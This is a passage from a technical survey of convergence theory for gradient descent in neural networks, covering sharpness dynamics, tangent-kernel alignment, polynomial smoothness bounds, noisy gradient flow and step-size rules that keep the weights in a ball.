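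This calculation does not explain why the sharpness rises. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) analyses the dynamics at the threshold but assumes the rise without explaining it. It adds that stochastic gradient descent behaves similarly but does not follow such a simple rule. Cohen and colleagues also found no fixed value at which the sharpness settles when the gradients are noisy.

The step size therefore affects the curvature that is supposed to justify it. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new threshold. They also tried resetting the step size at every step to one over the current sharpness, the choice with the largest guaranteed decrease in the loss. A constant step size of one over the initial sharpness clearly outperformed this rule, even though it often increased the loss from one step to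 the next.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens to the kernel in this regime. They measured its alignment with the vector of targets y by

yᵀKy / (‖y‖²‖K‖_F),

which is at most 1 and is large when the leading eigenvectors of K point along y. They trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with several step sizes and down to roughly the same loss. Larger step sizes gave a kernel that was better aligned with the targets.

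Most of the gain in alignment came while the sharpness was falling. In the vision transformer, the alignment rose by 0.0002 to 0.0007 per step in those phases and fell slightly while the sharpness was rising. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer linear network, the fall in sharpness contributes to the alignment.

A model that is linear in its weights and starts with output zero must move its weights a distance of √(yᵀK⁻¹y) to fit the targets y, where K is its kernel. Jiang and colleagues found that a normalised version of yᵀK⁻¹y dropped suddenly when the sharpness fell, and that the drop was larger with larger step sizes. So a linear model built on the new kernel would have a shorter distance to move, relative to the scale of the kernel. A proof that keeps the kernel close to its initial value rules out this improvement.

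## Can gradient descent be guaranteed without a ball around the initial weights?

The weights of standard networks often leave the region where the ball argument works. Outside it, a proof no longer has a lower bound on the singular values of the Jacobian J or a fixed constant that limits the curvature of the loss. Several proofs from 2026 replace the fixed constant with one that grows with the weights, and track it along the path of gradient descent. They show that gradient descent reaches weights with a small gradient, which does not by itself make the loss small.

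### Smoothness conditions that follow the path

A popular relaxation of smoothness, called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, bounds the norm of the Hessian by L₀ + L₁‖∇ℒ‖. As Mu and Klabjan recount, Jingzhao Zhang and co-authors proposed it in 2020 to explain why clipping large gradients helps. Later versions allow the bound to be any increasing function of the gradient norm, or a function of the loss.

The loss ½(ab − y)² violates all of these conditions, because its curvature a² + b² has no upper bound along the minimisers ab = y, where the gradient and the loss are zero. The conditions hold in special cases, such as deep linear networks whose layers stay balanced. In the two-weight network, balance means a = b, so a² + b² = 2ab, and a bound on the loss also bounds the curvature.

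Directional smoothness, which Mishkin and co-authors proposed in 2024, uses only the change in the gradient between the old and new weights, so it requires no bound elsewhere. But the new weights depend on the step size, so finding the step size means solving an equation. According to Mu and Klabjan, the existing analysis covers only convex functions.

Berahas, Roberts and Roosta (2024) instead assume that, at each step, one can get a smoothness constant for a ball of radius R around the current weights. It is difficult to choose R so that the ball contains the next weights. For the loss θ⁴/4 at θ = 5, the gradient is 125 and the curvature within distance R is at most 3(5 + R)². The guaranteed step length is the smaller of R and 125/(3(5 + R)²). This length is 0.1 for R = 0.1, about 0.19 for R = 10, and about 1.1 for the best choice, R ≈ 1.1. Choosing R well requires knowing how fast the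 curvature grows with distance.

### A polynomial in the size of the weights

Mu and Klabjan work out this growth for fully connected networks with D layers, one output and no biases. The width is arbitrary, and the activation can be tanh, GELU or any other function that is Lipschitz and has a Lipschitz derivative. The loss can be the square loss or the binary cross-entropy. For any two weight vectors θ and θ̃, however far apart,

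‖∇ℒ(θ̃) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖ ≤ C₀ (1 + √ℒ(θ)) P(‖θ‖, ‖θ̃‖) ‖θ̃ − θ‖,

where P is the sum of ‖θ‖ʲ‖θ̃‖ᵏ over all j and k with j + k ≤ 2D − 2. The constant C₀ depends on the layer sizes, the depth, the inputs and the activation.

Much like the proofs for a ball, the proof goes through the layers forwards for the activations and backwards for the derivatives. But it bounds the norm of each weight matrix by ‖θ‖, whereas near random initial weights a fixed bound such as 3 is enough.

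The degree 2D − 2 cannot be lower in general. For a chain of D weights with output w₁w₂⋯w_D, the tangent kernel is Dw^(2D−2) when all weights equal w. At a minimiser, this value is also the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

The curvature along a step depends on where the step ends, and the end depends on the step size. Mu and Klabjan avoid this circularity by noting that the end of the step is at most one step length further from the origin than its start. Expanding the powers of ‖θ̃‖ then leaves only powers of ‖θ‖ and of the step length. The result is a descent lemma with terms up to the power 2D of the step length, where the classical lemma stops at the square. With

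η = 1 / (C(1 + √ℒ(θ))(1 + ‖θ‖ + ‖θ‖² + … + ‖θ‖^(2D−2))),

every step lowers the loss by at least η‖∇ℒ‖²/(2D). The current weights and loss determine this step size, with no search and no knowledge of the next point.

The constant C makes the prescribed steps extremely short. It contains the factor 2^(2D+3)D⁵ times the largest layer size, counting the input as a layer. For a four-layer tanh network with 3,072 inputs between −1 and 1 and binary cross-entropy loss, the formula gives a step size of about 10⁻¹⁸ when the weights have norm 20 and the loss is 1.

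### Why the guaranteed rate depends on depth

The smallest squared gradient over the first T steps is at most of order 1/T^(1/D). Mu and Klabjan prove this by induction on ‖θ‖^(2D−2), but a shorter argument gives the same rate. Let s be the sum of the step sizes so far and ℒ₀ the initial loss.

1. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the sum of η‖∇ℒ‖² over all steps is at most 2Dℒ₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path has length at most √(2Dℒ₀s), so ‖θ‖ grows no faster than √s.
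2. The step size falls like 1/‖θ‖^(2D−2) for large weights, so it is at least c/(1 + s)^(D−1) for some c > 0.
3. Each step therefore raises (1 + s)^D by at least Dc, so s grows at least like T^(1/D). The smallest squared gradient is at most 2Dℒ₀/s.

For two layers, the bound on the squared gradient after T steps decreases as 1/√T. For eight layers, reducing this bound tenfold takes 10⁸ times as many steps.

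If the weights never leave a known ball ‖θ‖ ≤ R, gradient descent with a constant step size achieves a rate of 1/T in the number of steps T, at every depth. This corollary assumes that the weights stay in the ball, which a ball argument has to prove.

The slower rate also follows from a ball around θ₀ whose radius depends on the target accuracy. Suppose we want a gradient of length at most ε and use a step size of 1/S, where S bounds the curvature on the ball. Until the gradient is that small, each unit of path lowers the loss by at least ε/2, so the path is at most 2ℒ₀/ε long. By the first-exit argument, a ball of slightly larger radius contains the run, with no condition on the Jacobian. On this ball S is at most of order 1/ε^(2D−2), so the run needs at most 2Sℒ₀/ε² steps, which is of order 1/ε^(2D). Solving for ε² again gives a rate of 1/T^(1/D) for the squared gradient length. Mu and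 Klabjan's rule has the advantage that ε doesn't have to be fixed beforehand, so one run works for all accuracies.

### A small gradient without a small loss

Mu and Klabjan's theorem holds for every initialisation, including all weights zero. In a tanh network with two or more layers, the gradient is zero there, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The theorem holds for this run from the first step, although the loss never decreases. The ball argument excludes such initialisations because it requires α₀ > 0.

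The theorem also allows the weights to grow without limit, and it bounds the smallest gradient reached so far, not the latest one. It does not guarantee that the weights converge or that the network fits the data.

Mu and Klabjan tested their rule on CIFAR-10 with GELU networks whose hidden layers have 512 neurons. They trained for 100 epochs with the cross-entropy loss and batches of 512 images, although their theorem does not cover mini-batches or ten-class outputs. They kept the rule's dependence on the weights and the loss but replaced the constant C with a tunable one. Training was faster and more stable with the adaptive rule than with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1.

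The experiment therefore tests the shape of the rule, not its size. With four layers and an initial loss near ln 10, the loss of a uniform guess, the tuned rule starts at a step size of about 0.3. That is three times the largest constant rate and about seventeen orders of magnitude above the theoretical value in the example. Mu and Klabjan chose the constant rates by a search on a two-layer network and did not compare the rule with other decaying schedules.

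Mu and Klabjan also tested the effect of depth. Adding layers normally adds weights, so they built networks in which every layer reuses part of a single weight matrix. With both constant and adaptive step sizes, deeper networks trained more slowly, with eight layers the slowest. They take this as evidence that the rate really depends on D. But in the proof the slowdown comes from growing weights that force shorter steps, whereas they report in their appendix that deeper networks spend longer on a plateau near the start, where longer steps would help.

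The two-layer network was an exception. Its loss fell quickly, then levelled off above the losses of all the deeper networks. Over 1,000 epochs its weights kept growing while the loss hardly changed, which Mu and Klabjan interpret as convergence to a stationary point at infinity. A run like this can satisfy their theorem and still end with the highest loss of the networks compared.

### Almost every starting point

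Yuqing Wang's *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* obtains polynomial smoothness block by block. A block qualifies if polynomials in the norms of its weights and inputs bound its output, its derivatives and how fast both change. Sums, products and compositions of qualifying blocks also qualify, so checking the parts is enough. Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation with a positive constant in the denominator all qualify, so the result covers transformers with many layers.

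The PL inequality holds at a single point θ whenever the smallest eigenvalue μ(θ) of the tangent kernel there is positive. Wang shows that μ is positive at every point that gradient descent visits, for almost every start. The argument has three parts:

- The determinant of the kernel is a real-analytic function of the weights and inputs, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. One example with a nonsingular kernel therefore shows that almost all weights have one, for almost all inputs.
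- A gradient step maps weight vectors to weight vectors. Apart from finitely many step sizes, only a set of volume zero can land in another set of volume zero. So the starting points that reach a singular kernel after exactly k steps have volume zero.
- The union of these sets over all k still has volume zero.

The theorem also requires an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks before training, which rules out exceptional networks.

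However, μ can be positive at every step and still tend to zero, as happens with an analytic variant of the earlier one-weight model, f(θ) = 1 + (θ − 1)³. This model fits the target 2 exactly at θ = 2. But from θ = 0 with step size 0.1, gradient descent converges slowly to θ = 1, the only point where the kernel is zero, and the loss never falls below ½. Nearby starting points behave the same way, so choosing the start at random does not help.

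Wang's conclusions allow for this. Any stationary point with a nonsingular kernel fits the data, because Jᵀr = 0 then forces r = 0. But gradient descent can approach a point with a singular kernel even if the kernel is nonsingular at every iterate. The main theorem guarantees only that the gradient's norm is eventually at most a chosen ε.

### A ball around a stationary point

Polynomial smoothness gives a usable step size only on a bounded region. Wang places a ball around a stationary point θ* of the loss instead of around θ₀, and assumes that for some number ρ

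⟨∇ℒ(θ), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²

at every point of the ball where the gradient is longer than ε. The condition limits how strongly a gradient step can push the weights away from θ*. One step changes the squared distance to θ* by at most (2ρ + η)η‖∇ℒ‖². If the step size is at most (2 − δ)/S for some δ between 0 and 2, the descent lemma limits the sum of all η‖∇ℒ‖² to 2ℒ₀/δ. For ρ ≥ 0 and η ≤ 1, the weights therefore stay within

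R = √(‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + (4ρ + 2)ℒ₀/δ)

of θ* until the gradient is small. The smallest singular value of J plays no part in this argument.

If the loss is convex near θ*, then ρ = 0 and R does not depend on ε. Wang proves that the condition always holds with ρ = R/ε, but R then appears on both sides of its formula. Solving for it gives about 4ℒ₀/(δε) when ε is small, twice the radius 2ℒ₀/(δε) that the path-length argument gives for a ball around θ₀. Moving the centre from θ₀ to θ* therefore helps only where the loss has a favourable shape around θ*. The step size also depends on the position of θ*, which is unknown before training.

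For a common random initialisation, Wang derives a step size that depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, not on the largest width. The derivation requires several further assumptions, including that θ* is not much larger than θ₀ and that ε is not too small.

### One wide block

The argument needs one example with a nonsingular kernel. To get one, Wang requires a feedforward block near the output to have more than nd hidden neurons, where d is the dimension of the input and output. The same condition covers transformers with normalisation before each block. All other layers can be narrow.

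Mu and Klabjan object that this condition "never holds in practice". CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Wang anticipates this objection, arguing that the proofs near initialisation need every hidden layer to be wide, usually with a width that is a high power of n, and that the bound nd may not be sharp.

The width requirement is not sharp for an ordinary feedforward block. The proof considers only the block's output weights, and each of the d outputs has its own set of them. The kernel is nonsingular if the n vectors of hidden activations are linearly independent, which is possible with n neurons. That reduces the requirement for CIFAR-10 to 50,000 neurons in one layer. For a transformer, n is the number of training tokens, so Mu and Klabjan's objection still applies to language models.

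Mu and Klabjan also argue that Wang's smoothness bound cannot set the step size, because it uses the larger of the norms at the two ends of a step and the next weights are unknown. This criticism is easier to answer. If every step has length at most 1, the next weights have norm at most ‖θ‖ + 1, so the current weights determine a safe step size. However, Wang's bound does not specify the degree of the polynomial, which is needed to get a rate in T.

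### Noise in place of a ball

Tsipory and colleagues keep the lower bound on the tangent kernel but do not keep the weights near θ₀. They add noise to gradient flow, together with a matching weight decay:

dθ = −∇ℒ(θ) dt − τΛθ dt + √(2τ) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, τ is the temperature, which sets the noise strength, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of inverse variances of the initial weights.

If the loss were constant, the weight decay and the noise would balance exactly, so the weights would move but keep their initial distribution. After a long time they would effectively be a fresh draw from that distribution, at a distance of about √2‖θ₀‖ from θ₀. No small ball around θ₀ contains such a path, yet the kernel is as likely to be well conditioned at the end of the path as at the start.

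With a real loss, the long-run distribution is the initial one reweighted by e^(−ℒ/τ). The form of the second law of thermodynamics that applies here guarantees that the distribution of the weights never gets further from this long-run distribution, so it cannot get too far from the initial one either. When τ is small, an event with probability p at initialisation has probability of order p^(cτ) or less at any later time, for some constant c > 0.

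This avoids the uniform bound over a ball that is otherwise needed because the trained weights depend on the random draw. At θ₀, the kernel is badly conditioned with probability at most about exp(−cm/(n log n)), where m is the width. At a later time, the exponent shrinks to order τ times its initial size, so a badly conditioned kernel remains unlikely if m is well above n log n/τ. The bound holds at each time separately, so it does not rule out a badly conditioned kernel at some point during a run.

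The main theorem assumes a fixed depth, hidden layers of equal width and a smooth activation that is bounded in the last hidden layer. The inputs must have equal length, and an expected kernel of first-layer activations must have a positive smallest eigenvalue. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor that the noise maintains. If that eigenvalue does not shrink with n, the theorem already applies at a temperature of order 1/n and a width of order n², up to logarithms. But for networks with several hidden layers, the bound on the floor is of order n²τ. At that temperature the bound is of order n, which is too large to be useful. Bringing it below a target ℒ′ requires a temperature of order ℒ′/n² and a width of order n³/ℒ′. For n = 100 and ℒ′ = 0.1, the width is about 10⁷ neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

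More noise would allow narrower networks, but Tsipory and colleagues argue that τ cannot be much larger than 1/n. If it were, a known generalisation bound would make the training and test losses nearly equal, so a network that fits random labels would also have to predict new random labels, which is impossible.

In their appendix, they use a ball to prove that networks with one hidden layer reach zero loss with high probability if the noise is switched off at a fixed time and training continues with gradient flow. The proof adapts the argument of Song and colleagues, with the ball centred on the weights at the moment the noise stops. Random-matrix calculations do not apply directly to those weights, so they use the second-law bound to show that the needed properties of θ₀ still hold there. In the standard parameterisation, the probability of success approaches one if the input dimension is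 small compared with √n. The main theorem needs no ball and covers a larger class of networks, but it only guarantees that the loss falls to a positive floor.

In experiments with a one-hidden-layer network, the direction of the Jacobian moved far from its initial value under noise, and the training loss levelled off at a value proportional to τ. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between hidden activations stayed away from zero. The change in the Jacobian means that training was not lazy, but not necessarily that the network learned useful features, since noise alone would also turn the Jacobian.

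### Step sizes that impose a ball

A step-size rule can also force the weights to stay in a ball. In *Step by Step*, Sung, Khalil and colleagues (2025) use such a rule to limit a trained network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, not its weights. They write that how to control this constant had been settled only at the random initial weights.

For each layer, the rule caps the step size at Cg(t) divided by the sum of the per-example gradient norms for that layer, where C is a constant. Each layer then moves by at most 2Cg(t)/n in step t. If the numbers g(t) have a finite sum, each weight matrix stays in a ball around its initial value, whatever the loss. The norm of each matrix is then at most its initial norm plus the ball's radius. If the activation has slope at most 1, the product of these bounds over the layers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant with respect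 to its input.

With 100 examples, C = 1, and g(t) equal to 1 for 500 steps and then shrinking by 3% per step, each weight matrix can move by up to about 10.7. The guaranteed constant for a two-layer tanh network is therefore above 114.

The ball argument already gave a bound of this kind for very wide networks. Every weight matrix after the first has norm at most 3 in the ball, so the input constant of a tanh network with D layers is at most 3^(D−1) times the norm of the first matrix. Sung and colleagues don't need a large width or a well-conditioned kernel, but nothing ensures that their ball contains a solution, and training stops wherever the weights are once g(t) has decayed.

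Their convergence theorem therefore keeps the step size constant for a long time before the decay begins. The smallest gradient norm over T steps is then of order 1/√T, which is equivalent to the 1/T rate for the squared gradient norm that Mu and Klabjan prove for a known ball. As stated, the theorem caps the step size at the reciprocal of the loss's Lipschitz constant. The descent lemma instead needs the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which can be large even where that of the loss is small.

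Sung and colleagues tested the rule on small regression problems with tanh networks. Networks trained with a constant step size were about as regular as those trained with the decaying one.
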